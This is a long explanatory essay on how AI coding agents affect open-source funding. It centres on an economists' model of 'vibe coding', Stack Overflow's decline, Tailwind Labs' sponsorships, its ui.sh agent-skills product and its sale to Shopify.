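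The four economists define "vibe coding" as letting an AI agent select open-source packages and assemble them into software, often without the user reading documentation, reporting bugs or otherwise dealing with maintainers. They ask what happens to the supply of packages if most people work this way.

### What developers and users decide

In the model, a developer incurs a cost to write a package, learns how good it is, and then decides whether to publish it at a further cost. Each user picks a package, then decides whether to use it directly or through an AI agent. Direct users read the documentation and may discover something the developer sells. They can also bring the developer consulting work or a reputation. In the basic version of the model, users who go through an agent bring the developer nothing.

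Suppose publishing a package costs $500 and a user is worth $1 on average. A package with 1,000 users is worth publishing. If 70% of those users switch to AI agents, it earns only $300, and the developer keeps it private.

Each developer's choice also affects the others. When one keeps a package private, its would-be users go to the remaining packages, whose developers then earn more. But with fewer packages to build on, new software costs more to write. The model is in equilibrium when users have the packages they prefer, every package worth publishing is public, and the expected reward for writing another one only just covers the cost.

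In symbols, a package of quality q earns

Π(q) = π × q^σ ÷ (mₛ × q̄^σ)

Here π is the average reward per user, mₛ is the number of published packages, and q̄ is their average quality. The rest of the formula gives the package's share of all users, and σ measures how readily users move to a better package. The developer publishes if Π(q) is at least τ, the cost of publishing.

The economists assume that most packages are mediocre and a few are excellent, in proportions set by a number γ. The number of published packages is then

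mₛ = π ÷ (τ × Λ^σ)

where Λ, which depends only on γ and σ, is the ratio of average quality to the lowest quality worth publishing. If the reward per user halves, so does the number of published packages.

Writing a package costs

Φ = κ^(1−β) × U^(−β)

In this formula, κ is the cost of labour, and β is the weight of existing software, as opposed to labour, in making new software. U, the value people get from existing packages, equals q̄ × u × mₛ^(1/σ), so it rises with the packages' quality (q̄), ease of use (u) and number (mₛ).

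### Cheaper software against lost contact

AI enters the model through ζ, the productivity of using a package through an agent compared with using it directly. The share of use that goes through AI is

v = ζ^θ ÷ (1 + ζ^θ)

where θ measures how readily people switch between the two ways of working. If both are equally productive, ζ is 1 and half of all use goes through AI. With θ at 3, an agent only a third more productive than direct use takes 70%.

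AI makes packages easier to use, for developers as well as everyone else. Ease of use rises from 1 to

u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ)

At 70% AI use, u is about 1.49, which lowers the cost of writing a package by 12%. But AI also reduces the average reward per user to

π = π̄ × (1 − v)

where π̄ is the reward before AI. At 70% AI use, the reward falls by 70%.

In the paper's short-run case, developers work with AI while users still visit websites, so development costs fall without reducing developers' rewards. With the paper's preferred parameter values, developers write 16% more packages, but stiffer competition raises the standard a package has to meet, so the number published stays the same. Average quality rises by 5%.

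In the long run users switch too. The lower reward alone would cut the number of packages written to 22% of its old level. Lower development costs raise that by a factor of 1.16, to 26%. They can't make up the difference because a given percentage change in the reward affects the number of developers about 3.3 times as much as the same change in ease of use.

Only some of these results depend on the chosen values. The number of published packages always falls by exactly the share of use that goes through AI, because the economists assume that the reward falls by that share. Average quality and the benefit to users fall only if θ is greater than σ, meaning that people switch between AI and direct use more readily than between packages. The economists assume this too, reasoning that two ways of using the same package are closer substitutes than two different packages. If this were false, AI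 would be such an improvement that users would gain despite having fewer packages to choose from.

### How much AI users would have to be worth

The economists took their values from other people's research.

| Symbol | What it measures | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | weight of existing software in making new software | 1/3 | studies of production at technology firms |
| γ | how rare excellent packages are | 3 | how GitHub users distribute their stars, a kind of bookmark |
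| σ | how readily users switch packages | 1.5 | effect of a wider choice of video games on console sales |
| θ | how readily users switch between AI and direct use | 3 or 4 | experiments in which AI raised programmers' productivity by 26 to 56% |

Video games are a loose comparison for software packages, and the paper treats 1.5 as an upper limit because packages are probably harder to swap than games. The 70% share of AI use is illustrative. The nearest measurement the paper cites is that AI wrote 29% of Python functions, but a programmer whose assistant writes a function may still have read the documentation.

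They then drop the assumption that AI users are worth nothing. The next table shows the long-run change from a world without AI, calculated from their equations and values, with 70% of use going through AI and θ at 3.

| Worth of an AI user, compared with a direct user | Packages written | Packages published | Average quality | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −74% | −70% | −5% | −36% |
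| 35% | −45% | −45% | no change | no change |
| 84% | no change | −11% | +4% | +44% |
| 100% | +16% | no change | +5% | +57% |

The paper emphasises that an AI user has to be worth at least 84% of a direct one to keep as many developers writing packages as before, because the average reward can fall by no more than 11%. If AI users are worth nothing, 84% of developers' income has to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants. Existing software may matter more to new software than the economists assumed, and if β is 2/3, the highest value they consider plausible, the reward can fall by about 20%.

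Users need much less protection than that. At 35%, developers publish little more than half as many packages as before AI, but users are just as well off because AI makes the remaining packages so much easier to use. Still, 35% isn't ideal, because developers in the model publish too little even without AI, since they receive only a small part of the value they create. The paper puts development costs at about 0.1% of what users gain.

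### Ways to pay maintainers

The proposal most relevant to AI companies is a "Spotify for open source". Spotify pays music owners according to how often subscribers play their music. Similarly, an AI company would divide a share of its subscription income among maintainers according to how often its agents load their packages. The economists think this data would be cheap to collect, since AI platforms already meter their services closely.

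Suppose a coding assistant has 2 million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and its owner puts 1% of that revenue, or $400,000 a month, into the pool for maintainers. If Tailwind CSS accounts for 2% of recorded use, Tailwind Labs gets $8,000 a month. The owner would have to contribute about 3% for Tailwind Labs' share to cover one engineer at the salary Tailwind Labs advertised in 2024.

Such a scheme would need a better measure of use than the install count. It would also favour the maintainers of tools that are already popular, because coding agents tend to choose those.

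Koren argues that AI companies depend on open source staying alive. They can't just "freeze the current state of OSS", he told 404 Media, as quoted in SlashGear's *Looks Like Vibe Coding Is Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought*. But every AI company benefits from a well-maintained package whether or not it paid, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The paper acknowledges that the companies would have to coordinate.

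Its other, more familiar proposals are for foundations, companies and governments to give more money, and for maintainers to sell licences to large companies or charge for services. The paper cites an estimate that organisations already contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, but most of that is their employees' working time, which an independent company can't use to pay salaries.

### Stack Overflow loses its questions

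Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, is a good place to check whether AI reduces contact between people. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the site received 986 new questions in September 2026. That is 99.1% below its 2022 level, which works out to about 110,000 a month. People were still programming, and in the first quarter of 2026 they sent code to GitHub 80% more often than a year earlier.

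AI can't have caused all of the decline, because questions on Stack Overflow peaked at 207,000 in March 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT. To isolate AI's effect, researchers compared Stack Overflow with sites where ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. The earliest of these studies, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), used the forum's Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites. It subtracted the change on those sites from the change on Stack Overflow to remove shared trends, a method called difference-in-differences, and estimated that ChatGPT reduced posting by 15.6%. The version that Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs published in 2024 put the fall at about 25% within six months.

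Both figures measure the effect of the first ChatGPT over a few months. Nobody can extend this comparison to 2026 with much confidence, because sites that AI hasn't affected get harder to find each year.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, analysed more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 to see which kinds disappeared. They had an AI system grade a sample of 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to less than 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly on subjects that people had already discussed at length, which are the subjects a language model learns best. The study had no comparison site, but the researchers found no similar shift in subjects between 2019 and 2022.

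Han and colleagues conclude that more complex knowledge "persists", which is true of its share of the remaining questions but not of the number of such questions. If 15% of questions across the site were advanced in 2022, the site received about 16,500 advanced questions a month. By September 2026, it received fewer than 1,000 questions of any kind.

The pattern fits what happened to Tailwind's documentation, since "Which class rounds the corners?" is an easy question about a heavily documented tool. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) also cites a study in which the forum's newer users accounted for most of the decline. If beginners were also the first to stop visiting Tailwind's documentation, Tailwind Labs lost the visitors most likely to buy.

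Help-seeking fell far less, if at all, on the discussion site Reddit than on Stack Overflow. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people ask for information with other Reddit communities, and ruled out a fall of more than 3.4% in the months after ChatGPT's release. Gao and Hahn (2025) had found a fall of 8.3% in Reddit's advice communities. The damage therefore seems to depend a great deal on what people come to a site for.

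### More contact, of a worse kind

Open-source projects, unlike Stack Overflow, are receiving submissions from more people and programs than before. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) examined more than 2 million pull requests and issues (mostly bug reports and requests) from 294 widely used projects. It used earlier data to project what would have happened if trends had not changed in 2025, then compared that projection with what did happen. Pull requests rose, while maintainers accepted a smaller share of them and resolved a smaller share of issues. The effect was strongest among one-time contributors.

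In the model, AI users never contact the maintainer, so they take up none of the maintainer's time. In practice, an agent can write a plausible pull request in minutes, and a maintainer may need an hour to find out that it is wrong. The paper does mention one such case, in which the maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, reported that a fifth of the security reports he received in 2025 were worthless AI output.

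An article discussed on the forum Tildes under the title *who cleans up after the vibe coding party* credits Koren's group with more direct evidence. It reports that in experiments with six coding models, the packages that the models often recommended gained many downloads but not the engagement that sustains maintainers. The January paper contains no such experiments, so they may come from later work.

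The model also implies that developers will eventually publish fewer packages, but so far they are publishing more. Malo and colleagues counted new packages on four public registries. On PyPI, Python's main registry, yearly growth averaged 26% before ChatGPT, 1% over the next two years and 23% after coding agents arrived in February 2025. On crates.io, the Rust registry, the figures were 39%, 19% and 123%.

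This doesn't refute the long-run result, since maintainers may not have given up yet. It fits the short run better, when AI has lowered costs but rewards haven't yet fallen. Even in the short run, however, the number of published packages should stay level. The economists could answer that many of the new packages have no other users, so in their terms they hardly count as shared. Malo and colleagues tried to screen out short-lived packages. For example, they counted a PyPI project only if it had a second release within 90 days, and growth still sped up. But a second release doesn't show that anyone depends on a package or that anyone will maintain it in three years.

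### Where Tailwind fits the model

Tailwind Labs closely resembles the developer in the model's basic version, since it depended on people who read the documentation. But the model explains only part of the company's loss, because it covers only the contact with users lost to AI. It leaves out assistants that replace the paid product, customers who pay only once, and a market that runs out of newcomers.

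According to the equations, a package as good as Tailwind CSS should in the long run earn slightly more than before AI, about 8% with the values in the table, even if AI users are worth nothing. So many weaker packages disappear that the survivors gain enough users to make up for the lower reward. The lasting damage is that some packages are never written or published. Tailwind's losses in 2026 would then be temporary, lasting until its competitors gave up. But a long-run recovery would do little for a company six months from missing its payroll, and there is no sign of free component libraries disappearing.

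Despite the paper's description of vibe coding, users in its model pick a package first and only then decide whether to involve AI. Real coding agents often choose the package themselves, as they do with Tailwind CSS. Their preference for a popular framework can therefore bring it more users while its maintainer gets less from each. In the model, AI alone can't produce that combination.

The blog post *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?* replies directly to the paper and disputes its premise that many projects depend on contact with users. The objection is fair for a package whose maintainers work for a company that uses it. The paper allows for their pay in its extended version, as income that doesn't depend on how people use the software. Payments from a sponsor that values a framework's popularity, whether people or agents install it, also fit that description, as does money from a company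 such as Shopify that buys the maintainer outright. Tailwind Labs had very little income of that kind before 2026.

Commercial open-source companies generally seem to be coping with AI. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source projects, surveyed 225 founders and business leaders for a report published in November 2026. 72% described AI's effect as positive overall, and most companies had at least two sources of revenue. Nearly twice as many had responded to AI by opening up their main product as by closing it. The survey probably overstates how well companies are doing, because those that had already failed couldn't answer. It still suggests that relying on one source of income, as Tailwind Labs did, is unusual.

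Bleasel (2026) argues in *The value of open source* that because anyone could always copy open-source code, its value had to lie elsewhere, such as in a hosted version, the community or the people who spent years on the problem. Tailwind Labs had a community and experienced maintainers, but a CSS framework gives a company little to host.

Bleasel also thinks AI is speeding up maintainers' work. If so, it could offset much of the harm in the model. The number of published packages depends on the reward divided by the cost of publishing, so a 70% fall in both would leave it unchanged. (The paper's commentary says that higher publishing costs attract more developers, but its own formula gives the opposite result.)

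The evidence on maintenance is mixed at best. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) uses difference-in-differences to study projects that adopted GitHub's automated code reviewer in 2025. Maintainers dealt with people's pull requests faster, but they received many more pull requests, and their total reviewing work went up. Over time, people submitted fewer changes while bots kept submitting them at the higher rate, and the bots' changes took longer to review and merge.

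## January to December 2026: sponsors, a product for AI agents and the move to Shopify

Tailwind Labs already had a sponsorship programme when companies offered to help after the layoffs. It had launched the programme, its first, in July 2025, with one membership for individuals and three tiers for businesses. The table gives the prices and main benefits listed in Tailwind Labs' *Support the future of Tailwind CSS*.

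| Level | Price | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | $120 a year | a private chat group, Wathan's AGENTS.md file, editor themes and early documentation |
| Supporter | $500 a month | a logo on the sponsors page and Insider benefits for the whole team |
| Ambassador | $2,500 a month | a logo in a rotating spot on the home page, a place in the site's showcase, Tailwind Plus for the team and a private channel to Tailwind's staff |
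| Partner | $5,000 a month | a permanent logo on the home page, a featured place in the showcase, Tailwind Plus for the team and faster bug fixes |

Tailwind Weekly called the chat group the best reason for an individual to join, because the team took part and Wathan planned to share unfinished work there. It also recommended his AGENTS.md file to anyone tired of agents writing outdated Tailwind code. According to Tailwind Labs' *Become a Tailwind Insider*, members lose these benefits when they stop paying. The programme therefore brought in recurring income, which the paid library never had.

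A Partner pays $60,000 a year, as much as 500 Insiders. That would also buy 61 team licences for Tailwind Plus, which customers pay for only once. Walling had suggested charging larger companies $5,000 or $10,000 a year, at most a sixth of what Tailwind Labs was asking. In return, Partners could get a bug fixed quickly even if it affected hardly anyone else.

### Who joined after the layoffs

PPC Land reported that six companies announced their support on 8 January, two days after the layoffs: Vercel, Google AI Studio, Lovable, Gumroad, Profound and Macroscope. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, called Tailwind "foundational web infrastructure" and said he had contacted Wathan about a longer-term commitment. Wathan told Tighten that some of the new sponsors had ignored earlier approaches from his company.

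Several of the sponsors sell AI tools that produce Tailwind code. Lovable builds websites from written descriptions, and its founder, Anton Osika, said that every app built on it uses Tailwind. Google AI Studio turns a prompt into a working application. Cursor and Bolt, two other AI coding tools, were also sponsors.

Tailwind Labs typically turned away sponsors that sold component libraries or templates for Tailwind CSS, because they competed with its own products. By 2026, however, an AI tool that could build a whole page was probably a bigger threat to Tailwind Plus than another set of paid components.

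These payments resemble a voluntary version of the "Spotify for open source" that Koren and colleagues proposed. Hacker News users put Lovable's revenue at about $250 million a year. If Lovable paid 1% of that into a pool for maintainers and Tailwind Labs got 2% of the pool, as in the earlier example, Tailwind Labs would receive $50,000 a year. A Partner pays slightly more but can cancel at any time, and competitors that pay nothing can use the framework just as freely.

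### How much sponsors paid

PPC Land named 16 companies that it said were sponsors before the announcements of 8 January and put their contributions at about $1 million a year. It didn't give their tiers, but it probably assumed that all 16 were Partners, who would pay a total of $960,000 a year. However, the list includes Gumroad and Profound, which PPC Land also reported had joined on 8 January. The other 14 would have paid at most $840,000 a year, or $70,000 a month.

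Even that figure is probably too high for December 2025. If sponsorship had grown from nothing to $70,000 a month since July, it would have offset most of the fall in sales over those six months, and Wathan would have found a steady decline at Christmas only if his chart left out sponsorship. He also told Startups for the Rest of Us that the company had struggled to find sponsors before his podcast episode about the layoffs, so some of the 14 may also have joined in early January.

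The next table estimates yearly sponsorship income after 8 January. Tailwind Labs' *Google AI Studio supports Tailwind CSS* confirms that Google's team was a Partner, and Gumroad and Profound announced that they were too. Vercel's tier is a guess based on its direct access to Tailwind's staff. Macroscope's chief executive called his company "a small supporter".

| Sponsors | Number | Estimated income per year |
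|---|---|---|
| Earlier names on the list, if all were Partners | 14 | $840,000 |
| Google AI Studio, Gumroad, Profound and Vercel, as Partners | 4 | $240,000 |
| Lovable, at any of the three tiers | 1 | $6,000 to $60,000 |
| Macroscope, as a Supporter | 1 | $6,000 |
| Total | 20 | about $1.1 million |

The total is an estimate based on everyone paying the listed price, and it excludes individual members and companies that joined later. It's consistent with Wathan's statement in March 2026 that sponsorship from companies alone covered his expenses "without us even worrying about the products". Tailwind Labs had only four or five people left, and $1.1 million would pay four people $275,000 each, the salary it had advertised in 2024.

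The layoffs probably did more than the new sponsors to close the gap. By these estimates, the six companies that came forward on 8 January added $21,000 to $25,500 a month. Laying off three engineers saved about $69,000 a month if they earned the advertised salary. Sponsorship could support the company partly because it was now much smaller.

### Why Wathan didn't want to depend on sponsors

Wathan told Tighten that sponsorship was in many ways the best kind of revenue, because sponsors expected only that his team would maintain and improve the framework. But he was wary of relying on something close to charity, which he thought companies would cut first in hard times.

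He also suspected that the news coverage had attracted some of the sponsors. The layoffs had become a story about AI taking people's jobs, and a company could look like one of the "good guys" by helping. He was grateful however long the support lasted, but didn't know how long these companies could justify paying. He still wanted to solve a problem for customers who would find the solution worth more than its price.

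Walling disagreed that sponsorship was a donation. He told Wathan that he had worked at Drip, a company that relied on a program called Sidekiq to process background tasks. Drip could pay Sidekiq's maintainer only about $1,000 per installation, and Walling would gladly have paid more. He wanted Sidekiq to survive, and he remembered needing its priority support when something went wrong on a Saturday. Wathan agreed that many sponsors saw their payments as insurance, and said he had come to believe that they got real value for their money.

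### How sponsorship differs from the old funnel

The old sales model needed a constant supply of developers who would discover the paid library and buy it once. A sponsor already knows that it depends on Tailwind CSS, and it pays every month. The framework's popularity with AI agents also helps, since each company that makes a new AI tool for building sites with Tailwind is a possible sponsor, even if the tool's users never open the documentation.

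The money comes from far fewer customers, though. If Tailwind Labs lost one of its Partners, it would have to sell about 17 extra copies of Tailwind Plus a month to make up for it.

Sponsors were also paying partly to advertise on the website whose traffic had fallen. In Tailwind Labs' *Partners*, a later version of its pitch to companies, the founder of the email service Resend praised the home page for reaching "exactly the developers we want to reach". CodeRabbit, which sells AI code reviews, also valued the audience. Vercel emphasised access to the Tailwind team through Slack. Only Shopify's quotation was mainly about supporting the framework.

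A Partner paid $5,000 a month to have its logo on a website with 10 million monthly visitors, or 50 cents per thousand visitors. If traffic fell another 40%, the price would rise to 83 cents. An agent that downloads only the text of a documentation page doesn't show the logo to anyone, so Tailwind Labs still had some reason to want people on its website, though a sponsor that cared mostly about bug fixes might not mind if they stayed away.

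### What ui.sh sold

Tailwind Labs' next product, ui.sh, was for people who had stopped writing code themselves. Wathan told Startups for the Rest of Us that it would work with the AI tools they already used and help those tools produce better designs and code. He wanted to "teach the robots" what he and Schoger had learned. The profile *ui.sh* dates the first invitations to around March 2026.

The product consisted of skills, which are written instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* describes them as a way to give agents "procedural knowledge", and a user can install one with a single command. A simple skill for pricing pages might look like this invented example:

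```markdown
---
name: pricing-page
description: Use when building a page that compares plans.
---
- Make the recommended plan stand out from the others.
- Line up the prices so that people can compare them.
- Check that every button works from the keyboard.
```

The agent can read the short description first and open the rest only when the task matches. The software then adds the instructions to the model's input, as it does with a documentation page.

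At first, agents got the skills from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools and information. *UI design MCP server for Claude Code*, from the Tailwind CSS component library daisyUI, explains that an agent can request the details of a table or menu when it needs them, so its standing instructions don't have to contain the rules for every component.

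Suppose the developer of the hairdressers' booking software wants to replace the generic pricing page from earlier. With the skills described in ui.sh's *Changelog*, the work could go like this:

1. The developer types `/ideas` and asks for several designs. The agent builds them, and the developer compares them in a browser and picks one.
2. The developer types `/design` and asks for the full page. The agent loads the product's rules on colour, spacing, typography and accessibility, along with smaller details that agents tend to miss.
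3. The model writes the page with those rules in its input.
4. The developer uses `/make-responsive` to adapt the page to phones, then `/canonicalize-tailwind` to sort the classes and remove duplicates without changing how the page looks.

In 2021 the same developer might have bought a finished pricing section designed by Schoger. Here the developer buys written instructions based on some of Schoger's judgement, and a model uses them to design a new page. This suits a company whose customers want something specific to their business, but the result depends on how well the model follows the instructions.

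### From a remote server to local files

For the first few months, customers installed one general skill, `/ui`, which contained all the others, and many weren't sure what to do with it. The skills also had to work with every model, so the team couldn't make full use of abilities that only some models had, such as generating images.

The team therefore split `/ui` into nine skills that customers installed on their own computers. One, `/brand-kit`, uses an OpenAI image model to suggest a visual style for a new project. Another adds a dark mode and, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, can redraw pictures that would look wrong on a dark background. Customers could adapt local skills more easily, and their work no longer stopped when the server went down.

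The change may have made the subscription harder to justify. The server required an access token, so the company could cut off a customer who stopped paying. Text files keep working on the customer's computer after the payments stop, even if the licence forbids using them, so Wathan's old objection to subscriptions applied again. He could hope that frequent new models would make old skills less useful and give customers a reason to keep paying for updates.

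New models were also the main threat to the product. Wathan told Tighten that a new one came out every two weeks and behaved differently from the last, and that trying to build interfaces with AI felt like walking around a dark cave with his eyes closed. In an early review, *ui.sh*, Sahan warned that AI companies tend to build such knowledge into their models once it becomes widely known. A customer would then get good spacing and typography without paying for skills.

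Sahan sells a rival product, Tailkits, which gives agents finished components to assemble. He was otherwise friendly towards ui.sh and quoted Wathan's own description of it as "uncomfortably early". He noted that it favoured a single modern style and was meant for new designs, so it would be less useful to a company with an established look. Loading many instructions and producing several designs at once would also make the model process more text, which would raise the cost.

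With ui.sh, Wathan finally adopted subscriptions. A personal licence cost $120 a year, less than half the one-time price of Tailwind Plus. Businesses with more than $250,000 in annual revenue paid $300 for a licence that covered several users, and companies that wanted to build ui.sh into their own platforms had to negotiate a price.

He hasn't published sales or user figures. ui.sh would have needed about 920 business customers or 2,300 individuals renewing every year to pay one engineer at the salary advertised in 2024. That may have been possible for a team with Tailwind's reputation, but ui.sh still had visitors request an invitation after the move to local skills. TypeUI, a similar product from the makers of Flowbite, earned only about $30,000 a year, the equivalent of 250 personal ui.sh licences.

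### Shopify takes over

On 9 September 2026 Wathan announced that Tailwind Labs was joining Shopify, the Canadian company whose software runs online shops. BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* reported that the companies hadn't disclosed the price. (BetaKit's majority owner is an investment office belonging to two former Shopify leaders.)

Shopify had been one of the first large companies to build with Tailwind CSS, and PPC Land listed it among the sponsors in January. It had its own designers, so it was unlikely to buy Tailwind Plus, but it had good reason to care who maintained the free framework.

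Wathan made the deal mainly to give Tailwind CSS a stable home where people would keep maintaining it. He also said he had always wanted to develop it as part of a real product, so that his team would face the same problems as the framework's users. Shopify has online shops, a large administration area for merchants, a checkout and a shopping app. It is also working on shopping through AI agents, which may need new kinds of interface.

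The framework began in a similar way, as a by-product of KiteTail and Wathan's other projects. When Tailwind Labs later sold templates, it had to design them for businesses it made up.

He also gave a personal reason, writing that entrepreneurship had changed his life and that he believed in Shopify's aim of helping more people start businesses.

The announcement didn't mention the layoffs or the fall in revenue. Sponsors had been covering the company's expenses in March, but Wathan may have sold because he didn't trust that income to last and because ui.sh was still small. He was also under less pressure than most founders to hold out for a high price. He had told Startups for the Rest of Us that he had saved enough over the years to feel he had already "basically gotten an exit".

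Tailwind CSS and the company's other open-source projects kept the MIT licence, and Wathan's team would continue to lead them. The company stopped trying to grow its commercial business. Existing customers kept their access to Tailwind Plus and ui.sh, but both closed to new customers.

Since the deal, developers who discover Tailwind Plus in the documentation can no longer buy it, so visits to the site no longer bring in money for salaries. The deal also removed Wathan's stated reason for refusing the llms.txt file, because Shopify loses no sale when an agent reads the documentation instead of a developer. Giving agents better access to the documentation might even help Shopify, because its own programmers use the framework.

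Wathan didn't say what would happen to the sponsors. In its pitch to them, Tailwind Labs had said that Tailwind CSS "isn't owned by a big tech company" and that their money paid for the small team behind it. Sponsors that paid for advertising or quick bug fixes could still want both after the sale, but those that paid to keep the team employed had less reason to continue. A competitor of Shopify might also not want to support Shopify's staff.

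### Bun and Astro

Two other open-source companies had found buyers within the previous year. Front-End Fire's *Tailwind Has a New Home* (2026) described Tailwind's sale as one of a run of "acquihires", in which one company buys another largely for its staff. The podcast called the sale good news for everyone, since the team no longer had to worry about money and everyone could keep using the framework.

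In December 2025 Anthropic bought Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Bun had investors but no revenue. Anthropic used it to package and run Claude Code, so a serious fault in Bun could break one of Anthropic's most important products. In January 2026 Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, bought the company behind the site-building tool Astro. That company had tried to sell paid services without much success. Both projects stayed open source under the MIT licence.

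All three buyers could benefit from the free software without selling it. Cloudflare may get new hosting customers when more people build sites with Astro, much as Vercel may with Nuxt. Anthropic and Shopify benefit mainly because their own products depend on the software they bought. Shopify gains little when someone's AI agent installs Tailwind CSS for a website unrelated to shopping, so those 110 million weekly installs matter less to Shopify than its own use of the framework.

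Of the three companies, only Tailwind Labs had supported itself for years by selling its own products. Bun and Astro needed buyers even though AI hadn't destroyed a profitable business at either of them. Open-source companies struggled to earn money long before coding agents existed, and Tailwind's good years were unusual.

### One owner or twenty sponsors

A sponsor can stop paying and keep using Tailwind CSS for free, as long as enough other sponsors stay. Now that Shopify employs the team, it can't rely on other companies to fund the work. Paying for all of it makes sense as long as the framework is worth more to Shopify than the team's salaries, even though most of the benefit goes to others.

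Maintaining the framework may not be very expensive either. Wathan told Tighten that most changes to Tailwind CSS are now new utility classes that follow an existing pattern. He can ask Claude Code for them from his phone and, ten minutes later, have code and tests much like his own. He also thought an AI system could sort incoming bug reports and perhaps fix some without human help. Someone still has to decide which features belong in the framework, but that takes fewer people than writing them all by hand.

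On the other hand, Wathan had worried that a sponsor would cut Tailwind first in hard times, and an owner could do the same. Shopify could also reassign the team to its own products or focus on features that suit online shops. Walling had seen something similar at Drip, which adopted an interface framework released by Twitter. Two years later, he said, nobody was maintaining it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Tailwind Labs has 20 equal sponsors, each with a 20% chance of leaving in any year, and finds no replacements. After three years it can expect to have about half its income left. If it instead has one owner with a 5% chance of ending its support each year, the team has an 86% chance of keeping all its funding for three years and a 14% chance of losing it all.

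In this example, the owner is better on average, but its worst outcome is much worse. With 20 sponsors, the team would usually see income falling in time to respond. Having many sponsors helps less if they tend to leave together. Several of Tailwind's joined on the same day because of the same news story, and many were in the AI business, so a bad year for that industry could have cost the company a large part of its income at once.

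The MIT licence gives users some protection from a neglectful owner. In January some developers had suggested that Tailwind adopt the stricter AGPL licence, which can require companies that offer a program over a network to publish their changes and related source code. PPC Land pointed out that a stricter licence would probably split the community and that Tailwind couldn't withdraw the rights it had already granted. Shopify can't withdraw those rights either. Even if it broke Wathan's promise and changed the terms for future versions, anyone could copy the last MIT version and keep developing it.

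Such a copy, which programmers call a fork, could keep class names like `p-6` and `rounded-lg`, so existing websites could switch to it with few changes and AI models could write code for it without further training. Finding people to maintain it and a way to pay them would be harder, because most of those who know the framework best now work for Shopify.
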